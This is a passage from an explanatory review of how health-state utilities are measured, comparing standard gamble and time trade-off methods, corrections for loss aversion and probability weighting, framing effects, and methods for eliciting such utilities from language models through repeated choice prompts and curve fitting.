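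The median loss aversion coefficient, λ, was 2. Seventy-two percent of the students gave losses more weight than gains, while 13% did the opposite. Most also overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, though less strongly than in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. The median γ was 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, where 1 means no distortion.

| State | Time trade-off, before | Standard gamble, before | Time trade-off, after | Standard gamble, after |
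|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| 31221 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| 32341 | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

Before correction, the standard gamble gave significantly higher values than the time trade-off for all three states, by 0.085 to 0.128. After correction, the differences were 0.014 to 0.039 and no longer statistically significant.

Curvature had the opposite effect from the one the older explanation requires. In our example, the last three years were worth less than 30% of the ten, so correcting for curvature raised the time trade-off from 0.70 to 0.75. The students instead measured lost years back from the age of 70, and each further year lost mattered less to them than the one before, which economists call convex utility for losses. The median power was 0.757, so losing 30% of the years counted as 0.3^0.757 = 0.40 of losing them all. For a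 respondent like ours, the corrected time trade-off would then be 0.60 instead of 0.75. With λ = 2 it would fall to 0.43, well below the 0.60 from the standard gamble. In the experiment, correcting for curvature alone lowered the time trade-off value of 21211 from 0.665 to 0.611, widening the gap with the standard gamble.

Most of the convergence came from correcting for probability weighting. That correction alone lowered the standard gamble value of state 21211 from 0.750 to 0.643, slightly below the uncorrected time trade-off value. Correcting both methods for loss aversion alone left a gap of 0.09. The convergence is therefore fragile, because it depends on how the researchers drew the weighting curve. They joined each student's five measured points with straight lines. When they instead fitted Tversky and Kahneman's smooth curve to the weights and a power function to the years, gaps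 of 0.09 to 0.11 remained.

The corrected values are also suspiciously low. The Dutch value set gives 21211, a state with slight problems in walking and usual activities, a utility of 0.876. The students' time trade-off gave 0.665 before correction and 0.492 after, which would make life in that state about half as valuable as life in full health. Lipman and colleagues point out that using young, healthy students and the framing of the task may have lowered the values from the start, but the correction moved them further from the Dutch figure.

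*The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) raises a more worrying possibility. If the correction squeezes all values towards the middle of the scale, the two methods will converge whether or not it has removed a bias. Because full health stays fixed at 1, squeezing also widens the gap between full health and even the mildest illness. With uncorrected time trade-off values, curing someone in state 21211 gains 0.335, and keeping that person from declining to 32341, which includes severe pain, prevents a loss of 0.275. After correction, the cure gains 0.508 and the prevention avoids a loss of only 0.213. The corrected values therefore imply that curing slight problems does more than twice as much good as preventing a decline into severe pain, which is hard to believe.

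### What counts as a loss?

The formulas above depend on the assumption that respondents start from the life in poor health. Someone who starts from full health would see every outcome of the standard gamble as a loss, and someone who starts from death would see every outcome as a gain. Van Osch and colleagues worked out the correction for each case, using Tversky and Kahneman's weighting parameters and their λ of 2.25:

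| Reference point | Corrected utility | Result for p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Full health (all losses) | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.78 |
| Death (all gains) | w⁺(p) | 0.65 |
| The life in poor health (mixed) | w⁺(p)/[w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)] | 0.57 |

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting curves for gains and losses. So the same answer can mean a utility from 0.57 to 0.78, depending on something the respondent never states.

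Van Osch and colleagues tried the corrections on six states of rheumatoid arthritis, which healthy people valued by both methods. Treating every outcome as a loss hardly changed the standard gamble values, while treating every outcome as a gain brought them closest to the time trade-off values. The mixed correction put them below the time trade-off values. They considered this correction the most plausible because their instructions had told people to imagine the illness as their present condition, and they concluded that the time trade-off values were too high as well. Curvature had only a small effect in their data, too small to offset the upward bias from loss aversion and scale compatibility. This counts against Bleichrodt's suggestion that the errors in the time trade-off roughly cancel.

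Their case is weaker than it looks because they took the parameters from studies of money instead of measuring them. With the milder weighting that Lipman and colleagues found in their students, the mixed correction would lower 0.85 to 0.66 instead of 0.57. They also had no formula for correcting the time trade-off for loss aversion, so they compared a fully corrected method with a partly corrected one.

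### Do people recognise the corrected values as their own?

Both methods can give the same wrong value, so researchers have also asked respondents to judge the values. In *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2020), 119 students valued health states by both methods and then judged which values better reflected their views. They favoured the time trade-off, especially for severe states. When they were allowed to adjust the values, they lowered them on average. Both results fit the idea that standard gamble utilities are too high, and the adjustments suggest that time trade-off utilities may be too high as well.

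The 2022 Dutch study repeated the exercise with the composite time trade-off. After an explanation of what QALYs are for, people saw the utilities their answers implied and could change them. They left between 38% and 69% of the values unchanged, depending on the state, and when they made changes, they usually lowered the values of mild states. For state 13313, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.76, while the correction would have lowered it to 0.70. The correction may go too far, or people may have stayed close to the number on the screen, as they often do when adjusting a figure they were given.

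Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, put the corrected and uncorrected values side by side. They interviewed 66 German students, measured each one's loss aversion, assumed a standard curvature, and asked which of the two numbers better matched the student's view of each state. Most chose the uncorrected number, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state. The students also placed each state on a scale from 0 to 1 themselves:

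| State | Uncorrected | Corrected | Students' own placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.809 | 0.587 | 0.797 |
| 31231 | 0.733 | 0.481 | 0.631 |
| 33342 | 0.459 | 0.249 | 0.380 |

The students placed every state below its uncorrected value, so the correction seems to go in the right direction. But their placements are closer to the uncorrected values than to the corrected ones, which suggests that the correction is too large. Richelshagen and colleagues suspect that the reference point is the cause, because the correction would be too strong for anyone who did not see the years they gave up as a loss.

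All three studies asked people to endorse a number. Choosing or adjusting a number on a scale involves no sacrifice, so someone who hates giving up years may rate a state at 0.6 and still refuse the trade that 0.6 implies. A harder test would use each set of utilities to predict choices the respondents had not yet made, such as between eight years in one state and eleven in another, and see which set predicted more of them correctly.

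Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, tested the correction indirectly. Adults usually give up fewer years when they answer on behalf of a 10-year-old than when they answer for themselves, which gives the child's health states higher utilities. If greater loss aversion on the child's behalf caused this, correcting for it should bring the two sets of values together. Hoogenboom and Lipman measured loss aversion from both perspectives in 100 British adults. A slight majority were more loss averse for the child, but the correction widened the difference between the perspectives and made the values more variable. They concluded that it remains unclear whether to recommend the correction in practice.

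### Is loss aversion a bias or a value?

Even if researchers could measure λ perfectly, they would still have to decide whether to remove its effect. Bleichrodt argues that they should, because utilities are used to decide which treatments to fund. In Bleichrodt's view, such decisions should follow a theory of how to choose well, and expected utility is still the only serious candidate. Prospect theory describes how people do choose, including their mistakes. On this view, researchers should use prospect theory to correct the data and then apply expected utility to the result.

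Reversing the time trade-off question gives a stronger reason to conclude that the measured utility is not a property of the pain alone. Suppose our respondent's true utility for state 31141 is 0.54 and λ is 2. The usual question asks how many healthy years are as good as ten in pain. The respondent answers seven, which gives a utility of 0.70. The reversed question asks how many years in pain are as good as seven healthy ones. Bleichrodt predicts that the healthy life becomes the reference point, so the respondent gains years and loses health. If the loss of health also counts double, the answer is 19 years, which gives a utility of 7/19, or 0.37. The utility falls from 0.70 to 0.37 even though the pain is the same and only the starting point has changed.

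On the other hand, people may care more about losing something than about gaining it. *The Corrective Approach* quotes earlier researchers who argued that loss aversion may only reflect the greater emotional impact of losses. Someone who becomes unable to walk has lost an ability they relied on, and may reasonably think this worse than never gaining an equal benefit. Some people also refuse on principle to trade life for health. The correction cannot change their values, because a respondent who gives up no time has T₂ = T₁ and a utility of 1 for any λ.

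Lipman, Brouwer and Attema propose a compromise modelled on how economists treat time. When analysts compare treatments, they commonly discount future health, giving it less weight at a rate that policymakers choose. If respondents had already discounted distant years in their time trade-off answers, analysts should first remove that discounting so that it isn't applied twice. Researchers could treat loss aversion the same way by removing it from the utilities. A government that thought preventing a loss more important than achieving an equal gain could then add an explicit premium.

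This seems right for comparing the severity of harms. The loss of years inflates a time trade-off utility, but the researcher introduces that loss to measure the pain, and it is not part of the pain itself. A person who strongly dislikes giving up years will give up few of them to escape any illness, so their answers will make every illness look milder than they find it. But this argument supports correction only in principle, because the available corrections depend on an assumed reference point and people mostly do not accept the values they produce. Researchers can at least publish the indifference points, so that anyone with a better estimate of λ can recalculate the utilities.

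## How do the response scale and the wording change people's answers?

The units people answer in and the way the researcher describes the options would still influence their answers even after a perfect correction for loss aversion, probability weighting and curvature. Neither should matter, because equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference, a requirement called procedure invariance. *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2002) illustrates it with a client who considers 40 years with a back injury as good as 30 years in full health. If the interviewer then asks how many years with the injury are as good as 30 healthy ones, the client should answer 40. A client who answers 60 has given the injury a utility of 0.75 in the first answer and 0.50 in the second, and we can't tell which to use.

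### Scale compatibility

Scale compatibility predicts that people will give extra weight to years in the time trade-off simply because they answer in years. Suppose our respondent would find ten years in state 31141 as good as six healthy years if the units had no effect. Because the question draws attention to years, giving up four seems too much, and the respondent asks for seven healthy years instead, which raises the utility from 0.60 to 0.70. Loss aversion also makes people reluctant to give up years, so we cannot tell from a single answer which of the two was responsible.

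People answer the standard gamble with a probability, but the question contains three probabilities, and Bleichrodt works out the effect of concentrating on each. Concentrating on the certainty of living in the health state makes that option more attractive, so people require a higher probability of full health before they find the gamble equally good, and the utility rises. Concentrating on the chance of death makes the gamble less attractive, which also raises the utility. Concentrating on the chance of full health makes the gamble more attractive and lowers the utility. Scale compatibility does not predict which effect will dominate. Unlike probability weighting, it would disappear if the researcher fixed the probabilities and had people answer in another unit.

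### Reversing the time trade-off

The reversed time trade-off, which fixes the number of healthy years and asks how many years in state 31141 would be as good, can separate scale compatibility from loss aversion. In this version, loss aversion lowers the utility, as in the earlier example where it fell from 0.70 to 0.37. Scale compatibility still raises it. Because the answer is in years, the respondent gives the extra years in pain too much weight and asks for too few of them. If scale compatibility alone had led our respondent to answer seven healthy years in the ordinary question, they would answer ten years in pain in the reversed one, and the utility would stay at 0.70.

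Bleichrodt and Pinto asked 51 economics students in Barcelona the time trade-off question in both directions. In the first session, the students said how many healthy years were as good as 13, 19, 24, 31 and 38 years with back pain. Two weeks later, the researchers took each student's answers and asked how many years with back pain were as good as those numbers of healthy years. In *A Consistency Test of the Time Trade-Off*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan (2003) converted the answers of 42 of these students into utilities. The reversed question gave significantly lower utilities at 13, 19 and 24 years, as loss aversion predicts, but the utilities did not differ significantly at 31 or 38 years.

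Among 65 students in Murcia who valued two EQ-5D states, the reversed question again gave lower utilities at 13 and 24 years but not at 38. These students also answered the standard gamble. For the milder state, the ordinary time trade-off gave a higher utility than the standard gamble at 13 years and a lower one at 38, so even the direction of the usual gap between the methods depended on the length of life in the question.

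Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people with little time left refuse to trade it for health, while people with decades ahead trade more freely. If so, the ten-year questions behind the UK value set are in the range where loss aversion distorts answers most. The evidence is not conclusive, because the students always answered the ordinary question before the reversed one, and two other research teams found less sign of loss aversion, including one that asked each person for only a single choice. Longer periods can also make some answers unusable. For the worse of the two states, the researchers had to exclude 19 of the 65 Murcia students because their choices implied that they did not always want more years.

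A direct test of scale compatibility has to change the units of the answer, which is impossible when the health state is only a description. Bleichrodt and Pinto therefore used migraine, whose severity they could express in days per month. One question offered 34 years with 13 days of migraine a month, or a shorter life with only 4 days a month, and asked how long the shorter life would have to be for the two to be equally good. Two weeks later, a student who had answered 25 years would see the 34-year life again and say how many days of migraine a month would make a 25-year life equally good. A consistent student would say 4. If answering in days makes days count for more, the lighter migraine becomes a bigger advantage, and the student will give a number higher than 4.

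Three of four tests of scale compatibility gave the predicted result, and the fourth gave the opposite. Only one student gave the predicted answer in all four. In four further questions, loss aversion and scale compatibility predicted opposite answers. Three results favoured loss aversion and one favoured scale compatibility, but only one, in favour of loss aversion, was statistically significant. Both influences appear in averages, but they vary too much between people and between questions for a researcher to correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

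### What people look at

If scale compatibility works by directing attention, it should affect what people look at. In *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, Lipman and Pachur hid each piece of information behind a box on the screen, so their 167 British participants had to click to read it. The time trade-off had boxes for the length of each life and the health in it, and the standard gamble also had boxes for probabilities.

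In the time trade-off, people spent only slightly more time looking at durations than at health states. On a scale where 1 means an equal share of attention, durations scored 1.01 and health states 0.99 (p = 0.06). In the standard gamble, health states scored 1.16, probabilities 1.07 and durations 0.78. Durations scored lower there because each one was either ten years or "now", so people had little reason to keep checking them. People who spent more of their time on durations gave higher time trade-off utilities, as scale compatibility predicts, but the correlation was only 0.14. It also doesn't show that looking at durations changed anyone's answer, because people who already care about living long may look at them for longer.

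### Why values from different scales are not interchangeable

The response scale can reverse a ranking. Chapman and Johnson (1995), in *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, had people value health improvements, such as perfect eyesight, and commodities, such as a day's holiday in Bermuda. People ranked the health improvements above the commodities when they expressed the values in life expectancy, but below them when they expressed the values in money.

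Published utilities come from a mixture of scales. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles and found that 40% of measurements used the time trade-off, 31% a rating scale and 29% the standard gamble. On a rating scale, people mark how good a state is between two endpoints, without giving anything up. A rating of 70 out of 100, an indifference point of seven years out of ten and an indifference point at a 70% chance of full health all look like a utility of 0.70, but the same person could give each answer for a different health state. *Testing procedural invariance in the context of health* (Oliver, 2013) warns that health economists often treat methods based on choices and on valuations as interchangeable. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a language model by asking it to rate health states out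 of 100 and comparing the ratings with the UK value set.

### When people value the life they rejected more highly

In the time trade-off, if someone prefers one life to another, the preferred life should be worth more healthy years to them. Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, found that this often fails for very poor health states. They asked 48 women to imagine living with metastasised breast cancer that never got better or worse, and 34 preferred 25 years of it to 50. At the end, 33 of the 34 confirmed this preference. Yet in the time trade-off, 23 of those 33 said that the 50 years were worth more healthy years than the 25.

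Other groups of students gave similar answers about breast cancer and about having migraine for four and a half or five days a week. Of the 103 people who preferred the shorter life, 79 judged the longer one to be worth more healthy years.

Scale compatibility in its usual form cannot explain this. Both lives have the same illness and differ only in length, so giving years more weight might exaggerate the difference between them but could not make extra years desirable to someone who does not want them. Stalmeier and colleagues suggest that people name a fixed share of whatever period the question mentions. In the breast cancer experiments, those who contradicted themselves gave an average of 13.9 healthy years for the 25 years with the illness and 27.2 for the 50, or 56% and 54%. One participant explained, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?"

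The researchers showed 27 students that their answers conflicted. All of them recognised the conflict, but only four removed it, by changing their time trade-off answers. Nobody changed the direct choice, which suggests that it came closer to what they wanted. The problem also occurred in the breast cancer interviews with the 48 women, which used bisection to ask for the time trade-off as a series of choices.

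This casts doubt on the test of constant proportional trade-off. People who give up the same share of ten years and of twenty may value each year in the state equally, or they may only be calculating a percentage. The problem may extend beyond extreme illness. Abellan (2024) reports that for a middle range of EQ-5D states, people often want more years only up to a point. On average, about 22% of answers fit this pattern when people chose between lives of different lengths, and 34% did when they ranked them.

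### Could the conflicts be noise?

Choices and valuations can conflict even when people's preferences have not changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) make this argument about gambles for money in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Imagine 100 people who all slightly prefer $14 for certain to an even chance of $30. People make mistakes, so perhaps 80 of them choose the $14. Putting a value on the gamble is harder and produces more mistakes, so perhaps only 60 state a value below $14. The two methods then give results 20 percentage points apart, although all 100 people have the same preference throughout.

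O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to two collections of experiments, 747 in all. In roughly 70–80% of them, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing, as earlier researchers had reported. But 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences and noisy answers. Where the same people had both chosen and valued, however, the researchers could run a stricter test. Under specific assumptions about the shape of the noise, it rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half.

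Noise is a poor explanation for the breast cancer and migraine answers. The noise model assumes that each person's choices and valuations tend to favour the same life, so errors can move the valuations towards an even split but not past it. At most about half of the people who firmly preferred the shorter life should then have valued the longer life more highly, but 77% did.

### Describing the same options differently

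A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read the chances of being alive after each treatment, and others read the chances of being dead. For example, a 90% chance of surviving an operation is the same as a 10% chance of dying from it.

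Patients, students and physicians all found surgery substantially more attractive when its outcomes were described as chances of survival rather than chances of death. People usually avoid risk when they read about gains and accept it when they read about losses. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) notes that the reverse happened here, since surgery carries the greater immediate risk and people chose it more often when they read about survival. A likely reason is that a chance of dying during or soon after the operation stands out more than the matching chance of survival.

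The standard gamble can also be worded as a chance of perfect health or a risk of death. De Boer and colleagues offered their patients a chance of perfect health, while Robinson and colleagues listed risks of death. If people respond as they did to the lung cancer treatments, they will accept the gamble more readily when the interviewer mentions only the chance of perfect health, and their utilities will be lower. McNeil and colleagues did not measure utilities, so the size of that effect is unknown.

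They also found that people favoured surgery more when they knew the names of the treatments. Naming an illness could similarly affect how people value a health state. The EQ-5D does not name an illness, but Lipman and Pachur labelled their states "Depression", "Diabetes", "Arthritis" and "Wheelchair", so their participants may have responded to the names as well as the symptoms.

A health state's utility should not depend on which outcomes the gamble uses, once the researcher allows for the values of those outcomes. In *The measurement of patients' values in medicine* (1982), Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues had 64 patients value health states using a gamble between perfect health and death, and then using gambles with other health states as the outcomes. The patients' values differed significantly between the two kinds of gamble.

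The chained gamble depends on this consistency. Our respondent gave state 31141 a utility of 0.85 with death as the bad outcome. If a state with a utility of 0.318 replaces death, a consistent respondent should accept a 78% chance of full health, because 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.318 = 0.85. A respondent who still asks for 85% gets a utility of 0.90 instead, which cuts the disutility by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. Chained values are often higher than direct ones when researchers replace death with a milder outcome, so chaining may understate how bad mild harms are.

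### Does it matter that the choices are imaginary?

Respondents don't face the deaths or lost years of life they are asked about, so they might answer carelessly. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, tested this with 498 Dutch students and 1,298 American adults. They used the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, honest answers earn the most. The rewards did not change individual choices or average utilities in either method.

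The researchers deliberately added a default, an answer that stands unless the respondent changes it, to the American survey so that the rewards would have something to correct. The default shifted answers to the time trade-off but not the standard gamble, and rewards again had no effect. This supports using imaginary questions, but Baillon and colleagues concede that it is hard to explain to respondents why honest answers are in their interest under this rule. The rewards also encouraged honest reports about an imaginary choice, and could not show what people would do with their own lives at stake. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) adds that even when real and imaginary stakes give the same average answer, an experimental change, such as a new wording, may have a different effect under each.

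### Are there settled values to measure?

Many psychologists, including Devlin and colleagues, conclude from such results that people construct their values while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. On this view, no utility existed until the question prompted one, so the ordinary and reversed time trade-offs don't distort a single hidden utility in opposite directions. This account fits well with the students who saw their contradiction and kept it. It also fits the effect of the default in the American survey, which should have been small for people who already knew their answer.

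Defenders of the methods reply that people's preferences are stable enough for averages to be useful. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share, such as asking for too many healthy years. The reply is therefore more convincing for comparisons between health states than for the utilities themselves. Lipman and Pachur's participants gave higher average utilities in the standard gamble than in the time trade-off for all four states, but the two methods agree closely on how bad the states are relative to one another:

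| State | Disutility, time trade-off | Disutility, standard gamble | Severity relative to diabetes (time trade-off) | Severity relative to diabetes (standard gamble) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheelchair | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Arthritis | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Depression | 0.49 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

People who invented unrelated values for each question would not produce such similar ratios. The two methods could still share an error, and these four states are an easy test because they are neither so mild that a small error would multiply the ratio nor as bad as the illnesses for which people preferred fewer years.

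## How can the two protocols be put to a language model?

A researcher can put each offer to a language model separately, as often as necessary, and see how its choices change as the offer improves. Each request through the developer's programming interface starts a new conversation, and the model has no record of earlier ones unless the researcher includes it. People remember their earlier answers, so an interviewer cannot ask them the same question twenty times and treat each answer as new.

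### Writing the questions

Each prompt has to describe the health state and the two options, and also settle which of the three readings the answer should have. The examples below ask for a prediction about people, which surveys can check. They describe state 31141 in words, since the code itself might lead the model to recall a published value. This is a standard gamble question at p = 0.8:

> Consider this health state: moderate problems with walking, no problems with washing or dressing, no problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, no anxiety or depression.
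>
> Option A: Live in this health state for ten years, then die.
>
> Option B: Have a treatment with an 80% chance of ten years in full health, then death, and a 20% chance of a painless death within a week.
>
> The choice affects nobody else. Which option would most UK adults choose for themselves? Reply with only "A" or "B".

And this is a time trade-off question at seven healthy years:

> Consider this health state: moderate problems with walking, no problems with washing or dressing, no problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, no anxiety or depression.
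>
> Option A: Live in this health state for ten years, then die.
>
> Option B: Live in full health for seven years, then die.
>
> The choice affects nobody else. Which option would most UK adults choose for themselves? Reply with only "A" or "B".

The gamble states both the chance of full health and the risk of death, because people respond differently when told only one. For either of the other two readings, the researcher changes only the final question but must send a separate full set of requests.

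If the prompt asks what "most adults" would choose, the model's result should be compared with the human median. A model that predicts well will switch to the gamble at the probability where half of people would accept it, which is the median indifference point. Value sets, however, are based on means. For state 21111, Janssen and colleagues found a mean of 0.946 and a median of 1, so a perfect prediction of the majority would look wrong by 0.054 if compared with the mean.

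### Three ways to search for the indifference point

The quickest way is to ask the model, in a single request, what chance of full health would make the two options equally good. However, the model can give a plausible round number, or a published one, without comparing the options. Answering in probabilities or years also brings back the problem of scale compatibility. The number is still worth collecting, because a large gap between it and the model's choices would show that the number does not describe those choices.

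Bisection within one conversation is closer to what interviewers do, but the model's earlier answers are then part of its input. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how much an earlier answer affects a later one in 22 models that anyone can download. The study inserted a yes or no answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about the same thing. Switching the inserted answer changed the probability of a second yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in a very small one. Earlier questions influence people too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) cites a poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore in which agreement shifted by up to eight points depending on the order of the questions.

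Armstrong found that even the direction of the shift varies, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In one model, a first yes made a second yes more likely for only 12% of question pairs when the instructions described a survey respondent, and for 81% when they described a helpful assistant. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question fixed and found that a Llama 3.1 model tended to refuse again if it had refused before, so one refusal early in a bisection could lead the model to refuse the remaining questions.

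Asking all the questions in one conversation does not always change the answers much. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, both in one chat and separately. The largest average difference was 0.39 points, on a rating of responsibility for behaviour, and the main patterns stayed the same. But those questions did not depend on earlier answers, whereas in a bisection each answer determines the next offer, so an early shift affects every later offer.

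Bisection could miss the model's indifference point even if the model had no memory of its earlier answers. Suppose the indifference point is a 78% chance of full health, but the model's answers vary, so that it accepts a 75% chance in 37% of conversations. It refuses the first offer of 50%, so the second offer is 75%. If it happens to accept, the search continues between 50% and 75% and can never reach 78%.

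The third way is to use a fixed grid of offers chosen in advance, such as every ten percentage points from 0% to 100%. The researcher puts each offer to the model 20 times, each time in a new conversation. The model never sees two offers together, so no answer can act as an anchor for another, and a stray answer counts as one choice in 20 instead of ending the search in the wrong place. The researcher can then add a finer grid around the point where the choices change. Offers can differ by as little as a week, so the researcher can measure harms too mild for an interviewer's six-month steps.

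Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used a grid of this kind in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They had GPT-4o choose between two life stories, keeping one fixed and varying the other across ten income levels and ten ages at death, with 50 requests for each of the 100 combinations. For one pair of stories, the choices changed smoothly as income and lifespan rose. For another the pattern was moderately consistent, and for a third it was noisy, so a grid does not guarantee a clear indifference point. The grid's range also matters. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) used five average prices for saving an hour of travel, from $9.70 to $48.50, with 60 responses at each setting. If a model valued an hour at $100, the researcher would learn only that the value was above the top price.

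Each request should contain one question about one state. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had models rate a business venture on ten criteria, and many of the ratings changed when the models gave all ten in one reply instead of in ten separate replies. The requests must also be separate from one another. *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose what an invented person would do about an illness, with the person described either in a paragraph or as a list of attributes. When both versions ran in the same batch, the choices matched in all 40 cases. In a later run with one case per request, they differed about 80% of the time. Much of that difference is noise, since even at temperature 0 the most common choice for an identical prompt came up in only 53–57% of runs. But with that much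 noise, matching in all 40 cases suggests that one answer had influenced the other.

### Estimating the indifference point

The grid produces a count of choices at each probability. To turn the counts into a utility, we fit a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the gamble gets better:

P(gamble) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(p − p*)))

Here p* is the probability at which the model chooses the gamble half the time, which makes it the indifference point, and a is the steepness of the curve. If the model chose the gamble kᵢ times out of nᵢ at probability pᵢ, the best-fitting a and p* are the ones that maximise

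Σ [kᵢ ln P(pᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − P(pᵢ))]

In this invented example, the model answered 20 times at each of four probabilities:

| Chance of full health | Times the model chose the gamble | Number the fitted curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 17.7 |

The fit gives p* = 0.78 and a = 17, with a 95% confidence interval for p* of about 0.75 to 0.82. Drawing a straight line between the results at 0.7 and 0.8 instead gives 0.79. The time trade-off works the same way, with t healthy years in place of p, and the utility is t*/10.

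The slope a measures how quickly the choices change with p. With a = 17, the share of choices that go to the gamble rises from 25% at p = 0.72 to 75% at p = 0.85. If a is close to zero, the choices barely depend on the probability and p* is meaningless. A negative a would mean that the model chooses the gamble less often as the cure becomes more likely.

The slope depends on the temperature setting as well as the strength of the preference, so a steep slope does not necessarily mean a strong preference. When a model answers with a single token, the software divides the scores of "A" and "B" by the temperature T and then converts them into probabilities. If the gamble's score exceeds the other option's by k(p − p*), the slope a is k/T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the slope but does not change p*. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found the same stability in practice in *Utility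 Engineering*, where the average ratings they calculated from the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed with temperature (the correlations were above 0.99).

Many models' answers hardly vary when a question is repeated. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts. With such a model, the counts in our example might be 0, 0, 20 and 20. The curve then has no best fit, because a steeper curve always fits slightly better and any p* between 0.7 and 0.8 fits equally well. The researcher should report that interval, or narrow it by asking again at 0.71, 0.72 and so on.

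A narrow interval can be misleading, because twenty identical answers to one prompt amount to one piece of evidence. A slightly different prompt might move the switching point from 0.77 to 0.70. When answers are nearly deterministic, it is better to use the requests to test ten or twenty wordings of the question, find the switching point for each, and report the spread of those points.

### Checking that the answers reflect the health state

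A smooth curve can still come from something other than the health state, such as a habit of answering "A". Each of these controls changes something that should make no difference, or shows what the utility depends on:

| Control | How to run it | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | Put the gamble first in half the requests | A habit of choosing one position or letter |
| Labels and wording | Use 1 and 2 for A and B, and paraphrase the question | Answers that depend on the surface of the prompt |
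| Reasoning | Ask for an immediate answer, then allow reasoning first | A utility that depends on deliberation |
| Dominated option | Offer ten years in the state or ten in full health | Misreading or careless answering |
| Retest | Repeat the grid later on the same dated version of the model | Random variation |
| Refusals | Allow "equal" and "cannot choose" as answers | Forced choices that express no preference |
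| Persona | Compare no persona, a 40-year-old patient and a physician | A utility that belongs to one character |
| Unfamiliar states | Describe conditions that no value set covers | Recall of published values |

Order effects can be informative. Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o choosing between $3,000 and a car, where it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Abdel Haq and colleagues likewise found order effects largest when the model was nearly indifferent. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that the model always leans slightly towards "A" and the lean decides only close calls. We can add the lean to the curve as a term b:

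log-odds of the gamble = a(p − p*) + bs

where s is 1 when the gamble comes first and −1 when it comes second. With a = 17 and b = 1, the model switches at 0.72 in one order and 0.84 in the other, and using both orders equally recovers 0.78. The lean varies by model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* it was mostly small, but it reached 23 percentage points in GPT-5 mini.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed the labels, phrasing and language of their questions, and GPT-4o's ratings remained strongly correlated across the versions. For the two protocols, researchers should compare the indifference points rather than rely on correlation, which is too lenient a test. If a new wording raised every utility by 0.1, the correlation would still be perfect, but a state at 0.95 would be above full health.

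The answer format also affects the results. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared twelve tasks, from writing a poem to designing a deadly virus, and their choices were converted into ratings with "do nothing" at zero. In one version the models replied freely, and in the other the software made them pick an option. Each task stayed on the same side of zero in both versions, but the size of many ratings changed substantially, partly because the models often refused to choose between two tasks with ratings below zero when they could reply freely.

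The same experiment tested longer options by offering two tasks in a row. A pair's rating was roughly the sum of the two tasks' ratings, but not reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of the same tasks below it. This is a concern for the standard gamble, because the gamble has two possible outcomes and takes more words to describe than the certain option. Adding a neutral sentence to the certain option would show whether length alone changes p*.

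Reasoning before answering can change how consistent a model's choices are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 Nano passed this test in 25% of cases when it answered immediately and in 58% when it reasoned first, but GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 80% to 71% with reasoning. There is therefore no general reason to prefer one setting, and a researcher should report results for both.

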